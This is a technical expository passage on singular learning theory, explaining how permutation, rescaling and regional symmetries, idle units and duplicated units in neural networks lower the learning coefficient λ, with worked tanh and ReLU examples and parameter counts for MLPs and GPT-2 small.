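Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, tested what happens without these traps. Their method, syre, adds a small random vector θ₀ to the parameters before computing the loss and keeps that vector fixed during training. The shift alone would only move the symmetries, but weight decay still pulls the trainable part towards zero, which is no longer the centre of the symmetries. If the original loss has countably many mirror symmetries, under mild conditions the new total loss, including weight decay, has none with probability 1.

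Syre shifts K without changing its shape, so λ for a given function stays the same. It can only change which parameters training finds.

When a two-layer ReLU network started training on handwritten digits with some of its hidden units identical, ordinary training got stuck, and the final loss was worse the more identical units there were at the start. With syre, the starting point no longer affected the result. In standard training of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, however, a small random vector made no significant difference to accuracy, so any symmetry the ordinary network had kept was not noticeably reducing its accuracy.

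The benefits appeared in settings where networks are prone to collapse. Ziyin and colleagues trained a network on ten versions of the digit task in succession, each with the pixels in a different order. The number of dimensions spanned by the ordinary network's activations fell, as did its test accuracy, but both stayed roughly constant with syre. They saw the same pattern in a simulated walking robot on ground whose friction changed every five million steps, where syre also did better than weight decay alone.

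They also trained ResNet18 on unlabelled CIFAR-100 images and tested its features with a linear classifier. In the ordinary network, 70% of the eigenvalues that measure the spread of the learned features were close to zero. Applying syre to the network's final layers reduced this to 0%. Accuracy from the last layer rose from 22.2% to about 32%, while accuracy from the layer before the final ones stayed near 46.8%. The researchers conclude that symmetry explains about half of the gap between the two layers, although the rise of about 10 points is closer to two fifths of the original 24.6-point gap.

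It is also uncertain how much of that rise comes from removing symmetry. The last layer has a continuous rotation symmetry, which contains infinitely many reflections. According to the paper's theory, a random shift with ordinary weight decay does not remove all of them. The paper describes a stronger version of syre for such cases, which gives each parameter a slightly different weight decay, but the experiments used the simpler version.

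## Continuous symmetries: rescaling and change of basis

Rescaling a ReLU unit produces a curve of solutions, so unlike a permutation, it lowers the learning coefficient λ. In ordinary cases, each independent direction of continuous symmetry lowers λ by one half.

### Dividing out a symmetry

Suppose a group of transformations with g continuous parameters leaves the network's output unchanged. A small transformation moves an optimal parameter w slightly, and there are g basic ways to do this. If the g resulting directions are linearly independent, the parameters near w have coordinates (a, z), where a consists of g numbers giving the position along the symmetry and z of the other d − g. The output depends only on z, and so does K. Up to a bounded factor, the volume with K ≤ ε is therefore the volume in z times a fixed volume in a. If K also rises quadratically in every z direction, the formula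 for regular models applies to z, and

λ = (d − g)/2 and m = 1.

In the earlier example b·ReLU(ax), K is proportional to (ab − 1)² for positive a. Let u = ab and s = log a. The rescaling then changes s and leaves u alone, while K is proportional to (u − 1)². This substitution preserves areas exactly. If a runs from 1/2 to 2, s covers an interval of length log 4, and the region where (ab − 1)² ≤ ε has area

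2√ε · log 4 ≈ 2.77√ε.

So λ = 1/2, and only one of the two parameters counts.

Without the limits on a, the area would be infinite, because the curve ab = 1 is infinitely long. Moving the limits changes c but not λ. For example, if a runs from 1/20 to 20, the area is 12√ε. A prior that favours small weights acts in the same way as the limits.

The requirement that K be quadratic in z does not follow from the symmetry. For example, K = (ab − 1)⁴ has the same rescaling symmetry but is quartic in u − 1, so λ = 1/4.

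### Graziani's theorem

For networks with polynomial activations, Graziani proves a version that does not require listing the symmetries. Let R be the maximum rank of the network's Jacobian over all of parameter space. If the parameters are restricted to a bounded region with at least one optimal parameter in its interior, and the Jacobian has rank R at every optimal parameter in that region, then λ = R/2 and m = 1.

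In this setting, K is proportional to the squared distance between the coefficients of the computed polynomial and those of the true one. At an optimal parameter w, some R-by-R submatrix of the Jacobian has a nonzero determinant. This determinant stays nonzero near w, so the rank there is at least R. By definition the rank cannot exceed R, so it is constant near w.

The constant-rank theorem then gives coordinates on the parameters and the functions in which the network keeps the first R parameter coordinates and discards the rest. The change of coordinates on functions changes distances by at most a bounded factor, so K lies between two positive multiples of x₁² + … + x_R². The volume with K ≤ ε therefore scales as ε^(R/2), as in a regular model with R parameters.

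The proof also has to cover points on the edge of the region, because rescaling curves are unbounded and always reach it. The region contains only part of the neighbourhood of an edge point. Removing the rest can only reduce the volume, so it can't lower the exponent below R/2.

If the continuous symmetries account for all the redundancy at a typical parameter, then R = d − g and the theorem gives λ = (d − g)/2. A parameter with no idle or duplicate units can still have a Jacobian rank r below d − g. In that case, applying Lin's bound after removing the symmetry directions shows that the LLC is at most (d − g + r)/4, which is less than (d − g)/2.

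Graziani also gives two cases where this drop in rank can't happen. The first is a network with a single hidden layer, at most as many hidden units as inputs, at least as many hidden units as outputs, and an activation of degree three or more. The second allows several hidden layers but requires a much higher degree. With ten units per hidden layer, the degree must exceed 810 for one hidden layer and 72,900 for two.

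The argument also applies to many ReLU networks, even though K may not be analytic. A small change in the weights moves each unit's kink only slightly, so the change in the output is close to its first-order approximation when averaged over continuously distributed inputs. If the rescalings are the only directions with no first-order effect, K again lies between two positive multiples of |z|² near the optimal set, and λ = (d − g)/2.

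### Counting symmetries in real networks

A ReLU network has one rescaling per hidden unit. A common size for classifying small images of digits is 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 10 outputs. This network has 669,706 weights and biases and 1,024 rescalings, equal to 0.15% of the parameter count. If the true function needs the whole network and there is no other redundancy, λ is 334,341, compared with 334,853 for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

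For this network, permutations can lower the free energy more than rescalings do when data are limited. The (512!)² permuted copies lower it by about 5,370 nats for any number of examples n. Ignoring their effect on c, the rescalings lower it by 512·log n, which is about 4,720 nats at 10,000 examples and 7,070 at a million. The two effects are equal at about 36,000 examples.

Transformers have larger symmetry groups. An attention head scores how relevant token j is to token i by computing

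(W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j),

where x_i and x_j are the tokens' vectors and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix A, and W_K by the transposed inverse of A, leaves every score unchanged. If the head works in 64 dimensions, A has 64² = 4,096 entries, and each one gives a direction of symmetry. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head copies, have another 4,096.

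GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 such heads. The total is

12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648

directions, about 1% of its 124 million parameters. They lower λ by 589,824. As a share of the attention matrices alone, they come to 1/24, the head's dimension (64) divided by twice the width of the token vectors (768).

These may not be the only continuous symmetries of attention. Kohn's *Neuromanifolds* gives a complete list, for typical functions, for a simplified form of attention without softmax, the function that normally turns scores into weights that add up to one. The list contains the invertible matrices between queries and keys, a rescaling within each layer, and invertible matrices between neighbouring layers.

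In Kohn's smallest example, one layer has two-by-two query and key matrices and a one-by-two value matrix, with ten parameters in total. The parameters can vary in five independent directions without changing the function. Four come from changes of basis by invertible two-by-two matrices, and the fifth comes from multiplying the value matrix by a constant and dividing the query–key product by it. That leaves five of the ten dimensions, which is the dimension of the set of functions the layer can compute, so λ = 5/2 for a typical function.

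GPT-2 uses both softmax and residual connections. Softmax removes the rescaling symmetry, because doubling every score nonlinearly changes the weights it outputs. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, also rule out a change of basis confined to two neighbouring layers.

Normalisation layers also add symmetries, but they add an equal number of parameters. Batch normalisation standardises the input to each unit over a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. The standardisation cancels the scale of the unit's incoming weights and its original bias. A ReLU unit therefore has three directions of symmetry instead of one: the scale of the incoming weights, the bias, and the usual rescaling, which now trades the gain and shift against the outgoing weights. But the gain and shift are two extra parameters, so d − g is the same with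 and without batch normalisation, and in ordinary cases so is λ.

GPT-2 small uses layer normalisation, which standardises each token's vector instead. In 24 places, a linear layer with biases directly follows the normalisation and can absorb its 768 gains and 768 shifts. This gives 36,864 more directions, 3% as many as the attention matrices give. The model's feedforward layers contribute no rescalings because they use the activation function GELU, and doubling GELU's input does not double its output, as it would with ReLU.

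In both networks, the main symmetries that hold throughout parameter space lower λ by about 1% or less. If the measured LLC is far below d/2, most of the difference must have other causes.

### Where the count fails

The formula (d − g)/2 can fail even when the symmetry is present. For the earlier network b·(ax)^k, it gives the correct value of 1/2 if the true function is nonzero. If the true function is zero, the origin is also optimal, and every rescaling leaves it unchanged, so there is no symmetry coordinate to divide out at that point.

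For k = 1, λ stays at 1/2 and only m rises, from 1 to 2. For k ≥ 2, λ falls to 1/(2k). The LLC already has this value away from the origin on the axis a = 0, where the rescaling moves the parameter by changing b, so the fixed point at the origin isn't the cause. At those points, dividing out b leaves the single coordinate a, and K rises as a^(2k) instead of quadratically.

The functions this network can compute are all the multiples of x^k, which form a straight line. Graziani points out that the zero function is an ordinary point on that line. The low λ comes entirely from how the weights a and b parametrise the line.

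*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) identifies which combinations of permutations and rescalings leave a given parameter unchanged in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A continuous family of them does so only if some hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. At all other parameters, the rescalings provide one independent direction per hidden unit.

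In attention heads, λ can fall even as the number of symmetry directions decreases. The query and key matrices of one GPT-2 head together contain 98,304 weights. If both matrices have full rank 64, they have 64² = 4,096 symmetry directions. If K is also quadratic in their product, they contribute (98,304 − 4,096)/2 = 47,104 to λ.

If the true scores need only 32 dimensions and both matrices have rank 32, some invertible matrices A leave both matrices unchanged, so the number of symmetry directions drops from 4,096 to 3,072. The Jacobian rank drops much further, from 94,208 to 48,128. The contribution to λ is then between 24,064, the lower bound r/2, and 35,840, Lin's upper bound applied after removing the symmetry directions. Products of matrices like this one are deep linear networks, for which exact values of λ are known.

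### Regional symmetries of ReLU networks

ReLU networks also have continuous symmetries that hold only in part of parameter space. For every t ≥ −1,

ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − 1 − t) = ReLU(x − 1).

The inner unit has its kink at x = −t. The outer unit is zero until x reaches 1, so the kink has no effect on the output, and t can vary freely. If the outer bias were positive, the kink would appear in the output, which would fix t.

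Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which such freedom can arise:

- A unit never switches on. Units after the first hidden layer receive only non-negative inputs, so one with negative weights and a negative bias always outputs zero. All its weights are then free. Between two layers of width 10, this adds 20 flat directions beyond the unit's own rescaling.
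- Two units in consecutive layers are never active for the same input. The weight between them has no effect, which adds one flat direction.
- A later layer flattens details that earlier layers produced, so the parameters behind those details stop mattering.
- The outputs of a layer all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. A unit in the next layer can then change its weights in a direction perpendicular to that subspace without changing its response.

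If K is quadratic in the remaining directions, each flat direction lowers the LLC by one half, just as a global symmetry does. For example, a unit that sits between two layers of width 10 and never switches on has 20 flat directions, so it lowers the LLC by 10.

The freedom in these cases holds for every possible input. A unit that is inactive only on the observed data gives a similar freedom, but new inputs that activate the unit can remove that freedom.

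Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, give an exact criterion for networks with two hidden layers, the first of which has at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. Leaving aside a set of parameters with zero volume, a network has redundancy beyond permutation and rescaling exactly when the signs of the second layer's weights and biases follow one of three patterns:

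- Some unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on.
- Some unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias. It is always on and acts as a linear unit.
- All the weights from one first-layer unit are positive, while all the other weights and the biases are negative. The position of that first-layer unit's kink is then free, as in the example above.

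A change of basis can mix the information carried by linear units. Gegenfurtner and colleagues find q² flat directions beyond the rescalings when a layer has q linear units and q is smaller than both the number of inputs to that layer and the number of network outputs. Three such units therefore add nine flat directions, which lower the LLC by 4.5 if K is quadratic in the remaining directions.

These sign patterns are rare in wide layers. Each additional unit in the first layer roughly halves the chance that a given second-layer unit's weights and bias all have the same sign. Gegenfurtner and colleagues bound the share of parameter space where permutations and rescalings are the only symmetries. That share is between 84% and 92% for two hidden layers of five units, and above 99% for two layers of ten.

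Checking each pair of neighbouring layers is not enough to extend this criterion to deeper networks. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which both pairs of neighbouring layers have only the standard symmetries, but the whole network has additional ones.

With one hidden layer, typical parameters have no continuous redundancy except rescaling. Ramakrishnan proves that the parameters with only permutations and rescalings are dense, which means that an arbitrarily small change to any parameter can produce one. The exceptions include an unusual discrete redundancy based on the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. For two inputs x and y, the functions

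ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

and

ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10

are equal. The difference between them is the sum of the three arguments in the first expression, plus 4. In that sum x and y cancel, leaving −4.

This example contradicts a lemma of Grigsby and colleagues, which implies that the first network's only symmetries are permutations and rescalings. However, the second solution is just one more separate copy and does not affect λ. The network has three rescalings and 13 parameters, including three outgoing weights equal to 1. If the inputs cover the whole plane, the Jacobian has rank 10 at both solutions, so λ = 5 near each of them.

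### Functional dimension

Researchers measure a ReLU network's continuous redundancy using its functional dimension. For a finite set of inputs, they differentiate the network's outputs with respect to all the parameters and find the rank of the resulting matrix. The functional dimension is the largest rank that any such set gives. It equals the Jacobian rank r when the data cover the whole input space. Because of the rescalings, it can't exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

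Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of 5,000 randomly initialised networks of each of several shapes. Each network had a single output and 4, 5 or 6 layers, counting the output layer. The input and all hidden layers had the same width. The weights followed a standard initialisation for ReLU networks, and the biases were small. For each network, the number of random test inputs was 100 times the largest possible functional dimension. The table shows the share of networks that reached this maximum.

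| Width | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Extra redundancy was therefore common, and more so in deeper networks. When Grigsby and colleagues fixed the number of inputs at five and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with full functional dimension fell slightly. So the rise with width in the table also depends on having more inputs. They suggest that with more inputs, the kinks of units in neighbouring layers are more likely to cross, which makes the weights between those units matter.

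The percentages are lower bounds because a finite set of test inputs can miss a small region where some parameter has an effect. Grigsby and colleagues found the same overall pattern with other numbers of test inputs. Still, missed regions could explain some of the drop between two and three hidden layers at width 10. The share is above 99% with two hidden layers, according to the theorem of Gegenfurtner and colleagues, and was measured at 48% with three.

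The table also doesn't show how many dimensions the other networks lost, since a network counts as deficient whether it lacks one dimension or a hundred. In many shapes, the functional dimensions clustered at values spaced one network width apart. A four-layer network of width 15 has 735 parameters and a maximum functional dimension of 690, so one step down removes 15 dimensions and lowers the LLC by 7.5, or about 2%, if K is quadratic in the remaining directions. A unit that never switches on would remove twice as many dimensions as the width, and an unused weight would remove only one, so neither explains the spacing. Grigsby and colleagues suspect the cause is flattening by later layers or outputs confined to a subspace.

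All these networks were untrained. The experiment therefore measures how much of parameter space has regional symmetries, not whether training leads there.

A network's architecture never forces it to have low functional dimension if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every such architecture has an open set of parameters with no redundancy except permutation and rescaling. Earlier theorems covered networks whose layers never get wider and networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

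The proof uses the positions of the kinks in input space. A first-layer unit's kink lies along a flat surface. A later unit's kink bends where it crosses an earlier unit's, so the bends show which of the two units comes first. Grillo and Montúfar build networks layer by layer so that every unit's kink crosses those of all units in the neighbouring layers and no later layer flattens the crossings. For almost all parameters with these properties, the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. Small changes to the weights preserve the crossings, so the parameters form an open set.

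The largest functional dimension is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, which is 668,682 for the 784-512-512-10 network. If the true function comes from a typical parameter in the open set and the inputs cover the whole input space, every optimal parameter is a permuted or rescaled copy of that one. The global λ is then 668,682/2 = 334,341, the same value found earlier by counting rescalings.

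The open set may cover only a small part of parameter space. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of parameters that have a continuous redundancy beyond rescaling, even though no smaller network of the same depth could compute the same function. Removing every unnecessary unit therefore does not guarantee that λ equals (d − g)/2.

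## Idle and duplicated hidden units

A network with more hidden units than its task needs can reproduce the true function only if some of those units are idle or duplicated. At such parameters the Jacobian rank r is lower than usual, so the learning coefficient λ can fall below the value that the symmetries alone would give. How far it falls depends on how K rises along directions in the Jacobian's null space.

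### Why the rank falls

A tanh unit with one input and one output contributes a·tanh(bx) to the network. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are

tanh(bx) and a·x·sech²(bx),

where sech² is the derivative of tanh. A typical unit therefore adds two to the rank. An idle unit adds only one, because the second function vanishes when a = 0 and the first vanishes when b = 0. A duplicate adds nothing, because both of its functions are multiples of those that the other unit already supplies.

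Randomly chosen parameters almost never contain idle or duplicated hidden units, but optimal parameters always do if the true function needs fewer units than the network has. This is because the functions tanh(bx) for different positive b are linearly independent, so a surplus unit must either contribute nothing or share its b, up to sign, with another unit.

Other parameters might also have a low rank. Kohn and colleagues rule this out for fully connected networks whose activation is a high power, z^k. Let L be the number of weight matrices and D the largest number of units in any layer after the input. If

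k > 9·(D(D − 1))^(L−1),

the rank falls below its maximum exactly at the parameters with at least one idle or duplicate unit.

The proof concerns weight changes that have no first-order effect on the output. Let pᵢ be the polynomial that reaches unit i of the last hidden layer, and hᵢ its first-order change when the earlier weights change. The output is a combination of the powers pᵢ^k, so its first-order change is a combination of pᵢ^k and pᵢ^(k−1)·hᵢ. These terms must cancel if the change is to have no first-order effect. Mason's theorem, the polynomial analogue of the abc conjecture, limits such cancellation because it implies that polynomials that add up to zero cannot all consist of a few factors repeated many times. For large k, the terms can cancel only if each hᵢ that appears is a multiple of pᵢ, so that the change only rescales unit i. Kohn and colleagues work back through the layers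 and find that, in a network without idle or duplicate units, these rescalings are the only weight changes with no first-order effect.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows why the power matters. It has six weights and two rescalings. For k ≥ 3, its maximum rank is 4. Setting one outgoing weight to zero lowers the rank to 3, and making the two units duplicates of each other lowers it to 2. For k = 2, the network computes quadratic polynomials in two variables, which have only three coefficients, so the maximum rank is 3. Setting one outgoing weight to zero usually leaves the rank at 3. The theorem requires k > 18 for this network, but direct calculation shows that its conclusion holds from k = 3.

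Kohn and colleagues also show that an idle or duplicate unit enlarges the set of parameters that compute the same function. For a unit between two layers of width ten, the set gains at least nine dimensions. They interpret the result as a form of Occam's razor, since a lower rank means a lower LLC when K is exactly quadratic. But K is not quadratic at duplicate units, so the rank alone does not give the LLC there. The theorem also does not show that training moves towards these parameters.

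The equivalence also depends on the architecture. In convolutional networks with power activations, the only parameters of reduced rank are those that compute the zero function. Kohn and colleagues expect that a clean equivalence may fail for ReLU networks, which is consistent with the regional symmetries described earlier.

### What the rank implies for the coefficient

The earlier bound for networks with g continuous symmetries is a theorem that Graziani proves for polynomial networks. It applies only at parameters that have no idle or duplicate unit. With d′ = d − g, it is

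λ ≤ (d′ + r)/4.

Excluding units whose weights are all zero matters because rescaling does not move them, so the symmetry directions need not be independent at parameters with such units. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* calls a parameter "full" only if every weight matrix also has the largest rank its shape allows. Graziani's theorem uses fullness as a condition.

For high powers, every full parameter has r = d′. Any drop in rank that Kohn and colleagues find at these powers comes from an idle or duplicate unit, and Graziani's bound doesn't cover such units.

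Lin's original bound, (d + r)/4, covers idle and duplicated hidden units because it holds regardless of why the rank is low. Tanh networks have no continuous symmetries, so d′ = d and the two formulas are the same.

### Two tanh units where one is enough

The smallest useful example is the network

a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x)

with true function c·tanh(bx), where b and c are nonzero and the inputs cover an interval. It has four parameters, so d/2 = 2. Apart from swaps and sign flips, the optimal set consists of three lines:

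- a₂ = 0, with a₁ = c, b₁ = b and any b₂;
- b₂ = 0, with a₁ = c, b₁ = b and any a₂;
- b₁ = b₂ = b, with a₁ + a₂ = c.

Unit 2 is idle on the lines a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 0, which cross where both weights are zero. The line a₂ = 0 also meets the line of duplicates at b₂ = b.

**Unit 2 idle.** Take a₂ = 0 and a generic b₂, meaning any value except 0, b and −b. Write a₁ = c + α and b₁ = b + β. To first order, the error in the output is

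α·tanh(bx) + cβ·x·sech²(bx) + a₂·tanh(b₂x).

The three functions of x are linearly independent, so K is comparable to α² + β² + a₂². The weight b₂ is flat, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1. On the line b₂ = 0 with a₂ ≠ 0, the last term becomes a₂b₂x. There b₂ is the quadratic direction and a₂ is the flat one, so λ is again 3/2.

When both weights of unit 2, a₂ and b₂, are near zero, the unit contributes about a₂b₂x, and K is comparable to α² + β² + (a₂b₂)². The (a₂b₂)² term adds 1/2 to λ and raises m from 1 to 2. So λ is still 3/2, and the crossing of the idle lines a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 0 changes only the logarithmic factor.

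**Unit 2 a duplicate.** Now let both units be in use, with b₁ = b + β₁ and b₂ = b + β₂. Expanding each tanh around bx gives the error

(a₁ + a₂ − c)·tanh(bx) + (a₁β₁ + a₂β₂)·x·sech²(bx) + ½(a₁β₁² + a₂β₂²)·x²·tanh″(bx) + …

Call the first two coefficients s and u, and let t = b₁ − b₂ be the separation between the units. The third coefficient contains

a₁β₁² + a₂β₂² = (u² + a₁a₂t²)/(a₁ + a₂).

If s and u are both zero, the error is therefore about

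(a₁a₂/2c)·t²·x²·tanh″(bx).

Every later term then contains the same factor a₁a₂t² and at least one more power of t, so none of them affects λ. Since the three functions of x are independent, K is comparable to

s² + u² + (a₁a₂)²·t⁴.

When a₁ and a₂ are both nonzero, this expression behaves like s² + u² + t⁴. The remaining coordinate, a₁, determines how the units share the weight c. It is flat, so it adds nothing to λ, which is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4.

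The formula in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* gives the same value once the flat direction is left out, with 2λ = 1 + 1 + 1/2.

For a numerical check, let b = c = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1/2. At x = 1 the true output is 0.7616. Raising both incoming weights to 1.1 changes it to 0.8005. Raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 changes it only to 0.7584, an error twelve times smaller. Moving the weights by 0.05 in opposite directions instead reduces that error by a factor of four and its square by a factor of sixteen.

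The idle and duplicate lines meet at a₂ = 0 and b₂ = b. Near this point, a₁ is close to c, so K is comparable to s² + u² + a₂²t⁴. The terms s² and u² each add 1/2 to λ. By the product rule, a₂²t⁴ adds the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is still 5/4.

This meeting point does not even produce a logarithm. For a given a₂, the separation t can range up to a multiple of ε^(1/4)/√|a₂|. The range widens as a₂ approaches zero, but the integral of 1/√|a₂| is finite. The corresponding integral for the cross (xy)², of 1/|x|, diverges.

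The table lists the values. Its last column gives λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, in nats, for n = one million examples.

| Position of unit 2 | r | r/2 | (4 + r)/4 | λ | m | Nats at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂ = 0, b₂ generic | 3 | 3/2 | 7/4 | 3/2 | 1 | 20.7 |
| a₂ = b₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 2 | 18.1 |
| Duplicate, both units in use | 2 | 1 | 3/2 | 5/4 | 1 | 17.3 |
| Duplicate with a₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 3/2 | 5/4 | 1 | 17.3 |

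At a million examples, the difference of 1/4 in λ between the generic idle position and the duplicate gives the duplicate an advantage of 3.45 nats, or odds of about 32 to 1, ignoring constants. Its advantage over the crossing at a₂ = b₂ = 0 is only 0.8 nats, because the logarithmic factor offsets most of the difference in λ. With fewer than about 5,500 examples, the logarithmic factor outweighs that difference, though the constants could easily shift this threshold.

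The global λ is 5/4. A network with one unit would have λ = 1, so the surplus unit adds about 3.45 nats to a Bayesian learner's cumulative log loss over a million examples. The Bayesian information criterion would penalize the unit's two extra parameters by 13.8 nats.

### A fourth power, not a crossing

λ is 5/4 everywhere on the line of duplicates, even where the optimal set is a single smooth line. It is still 5/4 where the line of duplicates meets an idle line, and it stays at 3/2 where the two idle lines cross. Duplication lowers λ because separating the units changes the output only at second order and K only at fourth order.

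The swap symmetry explains the fourth power only at the midpoint a₁ = a₂, where the earlier argument about evenness applies, but the fourth power appears for every way of dividing c between the units. The rank also does not explain the difference between duplicates and the crossing of the idle lines, since it is 2 in both cases.

Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari analysed the same kind of line in 2000. They studied networks in which the smaller network does not fit the target exactly. Suppose c·tanh(bx) is the best fit with one unit, and e(x) is the error that remains. Separating two duplicates then changes the loss by about

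−(a₁a₂/2c)·t²·E[e(x)·x²·tanh″(bx)],

where E is the average over inputs. This is quadratic in t, and its sign depends on whether a₁ and a₂ have the same sign. Unless the average happens to be zero, one part of the line consists of local minima and the rest of saddle points. Fukumizu and Amari used this structure to explain plateaus, long stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls. When one unit is enough, e(x) is zero, the quadratic term disappears, and the fourth power remains.

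The fourth power also depends on a smooth activation. Consider two ReLU units with incoming weights fixed at 1,

a₁·ReLU(x − p₁) + a₂·ReLU(x − p₂),

and true function c·ReLU(x). Suppose the kinks p₁ and p₂ move apart by t, while a₁ + a₂ stays at c and a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ stays at zero. The output changes only between the kinks, by an amount proportional to t over an interval of length t. Its mean square is therefore proportional to |t|³. This direction adds 1/3 to λ instead of 1/4, so duplicates have λ = 4/3. Lin's bound, without the flat direction, would allow at most 5/4, but it applies only when K is analytic.

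### More inputs and outputs

In most layer shapes, duplicates have no advantage over idle units. With N inputs and M outputs, each tanh unit has N incoming and M outgoing weights. If a surplus unit's outgoing weights are zero and its incoming weights are generic, K rises quadratically in the M outgoing weights, and the unit adds M/2 to λ. If only the incoming weights are zero, the unit adds N/2.

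For a duplicate, the separation t is now a vector with N entries. Split the surplus unit's outgoing weights into a part α in the direction of the needed unit's outgoing weights and a perpendicular part e with M − 1 entries. Near the point where the idle and duplicate sets meet, K is comparable to

|s|² + |u|² + |e|²·|t|² + α²·|t|⁴.

The coordinates s and u account for the needed unit's own M + N weights. The other two terms add the smallest of

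M/2, N/2 and (N + M − 1)/4.

The last value comes from the region where t and e both have size about ε^(1/4), while α varies freely. This region restricts N + M − 1 directions, and each adds 1/4.

Duplication therefore gives a lower λ than an idle unit only when N = M, and always by 1/4. With ten inputs and ten outputs, the surplus unit adds 4.75 to λ as a duplicate and 5 as an idle unit. With ten inputs and one output, a duplicate in use has ten fourth-power directions and adds 2.5, whereas an idle unit with a zero outgoing weight adds only 0.5. The order of the values in the two-unit example is specific to that network's shape.

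### Many surplus units

Several surplus units can lower λ much further relative to d/2, because their effects on the output can cancel each other. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* covers this case for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The activation function must be analytic and equal zero at zero. Tanh and swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU, both meet these conditions.

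Take one input, one output and h surplus tanh units, and start from the point where all their weights are zero. Together they contribute

(Σaᵢbᵢ)·x − ⅓(Σaᵢbᵢ³)·x³ + (2/15)(Σaᵢbᵢ⁵)·x⁵ − …

K is small only if all these sums are small. One way to make them small is to restrict the incoming weights to a small size δ, which multiplies the volume by δ^h. The sum of order j then has size δ^j or less. If δ^j is below √ε, that sum needs no further restriction. Otherwise, restricting the outgoing weights to bring the sum down to √ε multiplies the volume by a further √ε/δ^j. The exponent λ comes from the choice of δ that leaves the most volume.

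*Upper Bounds* states the result as a rule for counting independent effects on the output. Each effect has an order, which is the order at which the incoming weights produce it. The rule counts the lowest-order effects first, until their orders add up to the number of incoming weights on the surplus units, here h. The count can include a fraction of the last effect, and it never exceeds the number of outgoing weights. Each counted effect adds 1/2 to λ, and a fraction of an effect adds the same fraction of 1/2.

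For tanh units near zero, the effects that count have orders 1, 3, 5 and so on. For surplus units with zero outgoing weights and the same incoming weight as a needed unit, the orders are 2, 3, 4 and so on, because the needed unit can absorb the effects of order zero and one. With one surplus unit, the orders of the counted effects must total 1. This allows one effect near zero, which adds 1/2 to λ, or half an effect near the needed unit, which adds 1/4, as in the two-unit example.

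The table shows how much h surplus units add to λ at different optimal parameters, and how much they would add in a regular model.

| Surplus units | Regular model | Zero outgoing, generic incoming weights | All weights zero | Zero outgoing weights, incoming weights copied from a needed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 2.17 |
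| 100 | 100 | 50 | 5 | 6.36 |

For one input and tanh units, the smaller value in the last two columns is exact, because it matches the learning coefficient Miki Aoyagi derived in 2009. For large h it grows roughly as √h/2. A hundred surplus units therefore add only 5 to λ, a penalty of 69 nats at a million examples. The penalty under the Bayesian information criterion would be 1,382 nats.

The low values again come from directions in which K rises more slowly than quadratically. Suppose two surplus units have zero incoming weights and nonzero outgoing weights a₂ and a₃ that differ in size. The optimal set is smooth near this point. K rises quadratically with a₂b₂ + a₃b₃, but where that sum is zero, the cubic term dominates and K rises as the sixth power of the incoming weights. The first direction adds 1/2 to λ and the second adds 1/6, so the two units add 2/3. They add the same amount at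 the point where all their weights are zero.

How much a group of duplicates adds to the learning coefficient depends on the signs of the outgoing weights. If a needed unit and its h duplicates all have outgoing weights of the same sign, their second-order effects cannot cancel. K then rises as a fourth power in h independent directions, and the duplicates add h/4, which is 0.75 for three duplicates. If some outgoing weights have the opposite sign, the second-order effects can cancel and leave only third-order ones. Three duplicates then add 2/3, as the shopping rule gives with a budget of 3 and prices of 2 and 3.

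The activation function determines when copying a needed unit stops being the best use of surplus units. For tanh with one input and one output, if there are at most nine surplus units, copying gives a λ at least as low as setting all their weights to zero. For swish the limit is 17. Near zero, swish has effects of order 1, 2, 4, 6, …, so it has more low-order effects than tanh, and this gives its all-zero point a higher λ. For the activation e^x − 1, which has effects of every order, copying never gives a higher λ than setting the weights to zero.

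With more than one input, the shopping rule is guaranteed to give only an upper bound on λ. The proof covers the directions of the incoming weights in which the relevant effects respond independently to the outgoing weights. Other directions may contain more volume and so lower λ further. The difference can be large in linear networks. With ten inputs, ten hidden units, ten outputs and a true function of zero, the bound is 50 and the exact λ is 37.5, compared with a regular value of 100.

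## Where branches of the optimal set cross or touch

The optimal set is not smooth where it crosses itself, touches itself or comes to a sharp point, but the learning coefficient λ is not always lower at such places. In the two-unit tanh network discussed earlier, λ is lower along the smooth line of duplicates than where the two idle lines cross. λ does fall where branches touch, or where enough of them pass through one point. A plain crossing of two branches changes only the multiplicity m.

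### Curves in the plane

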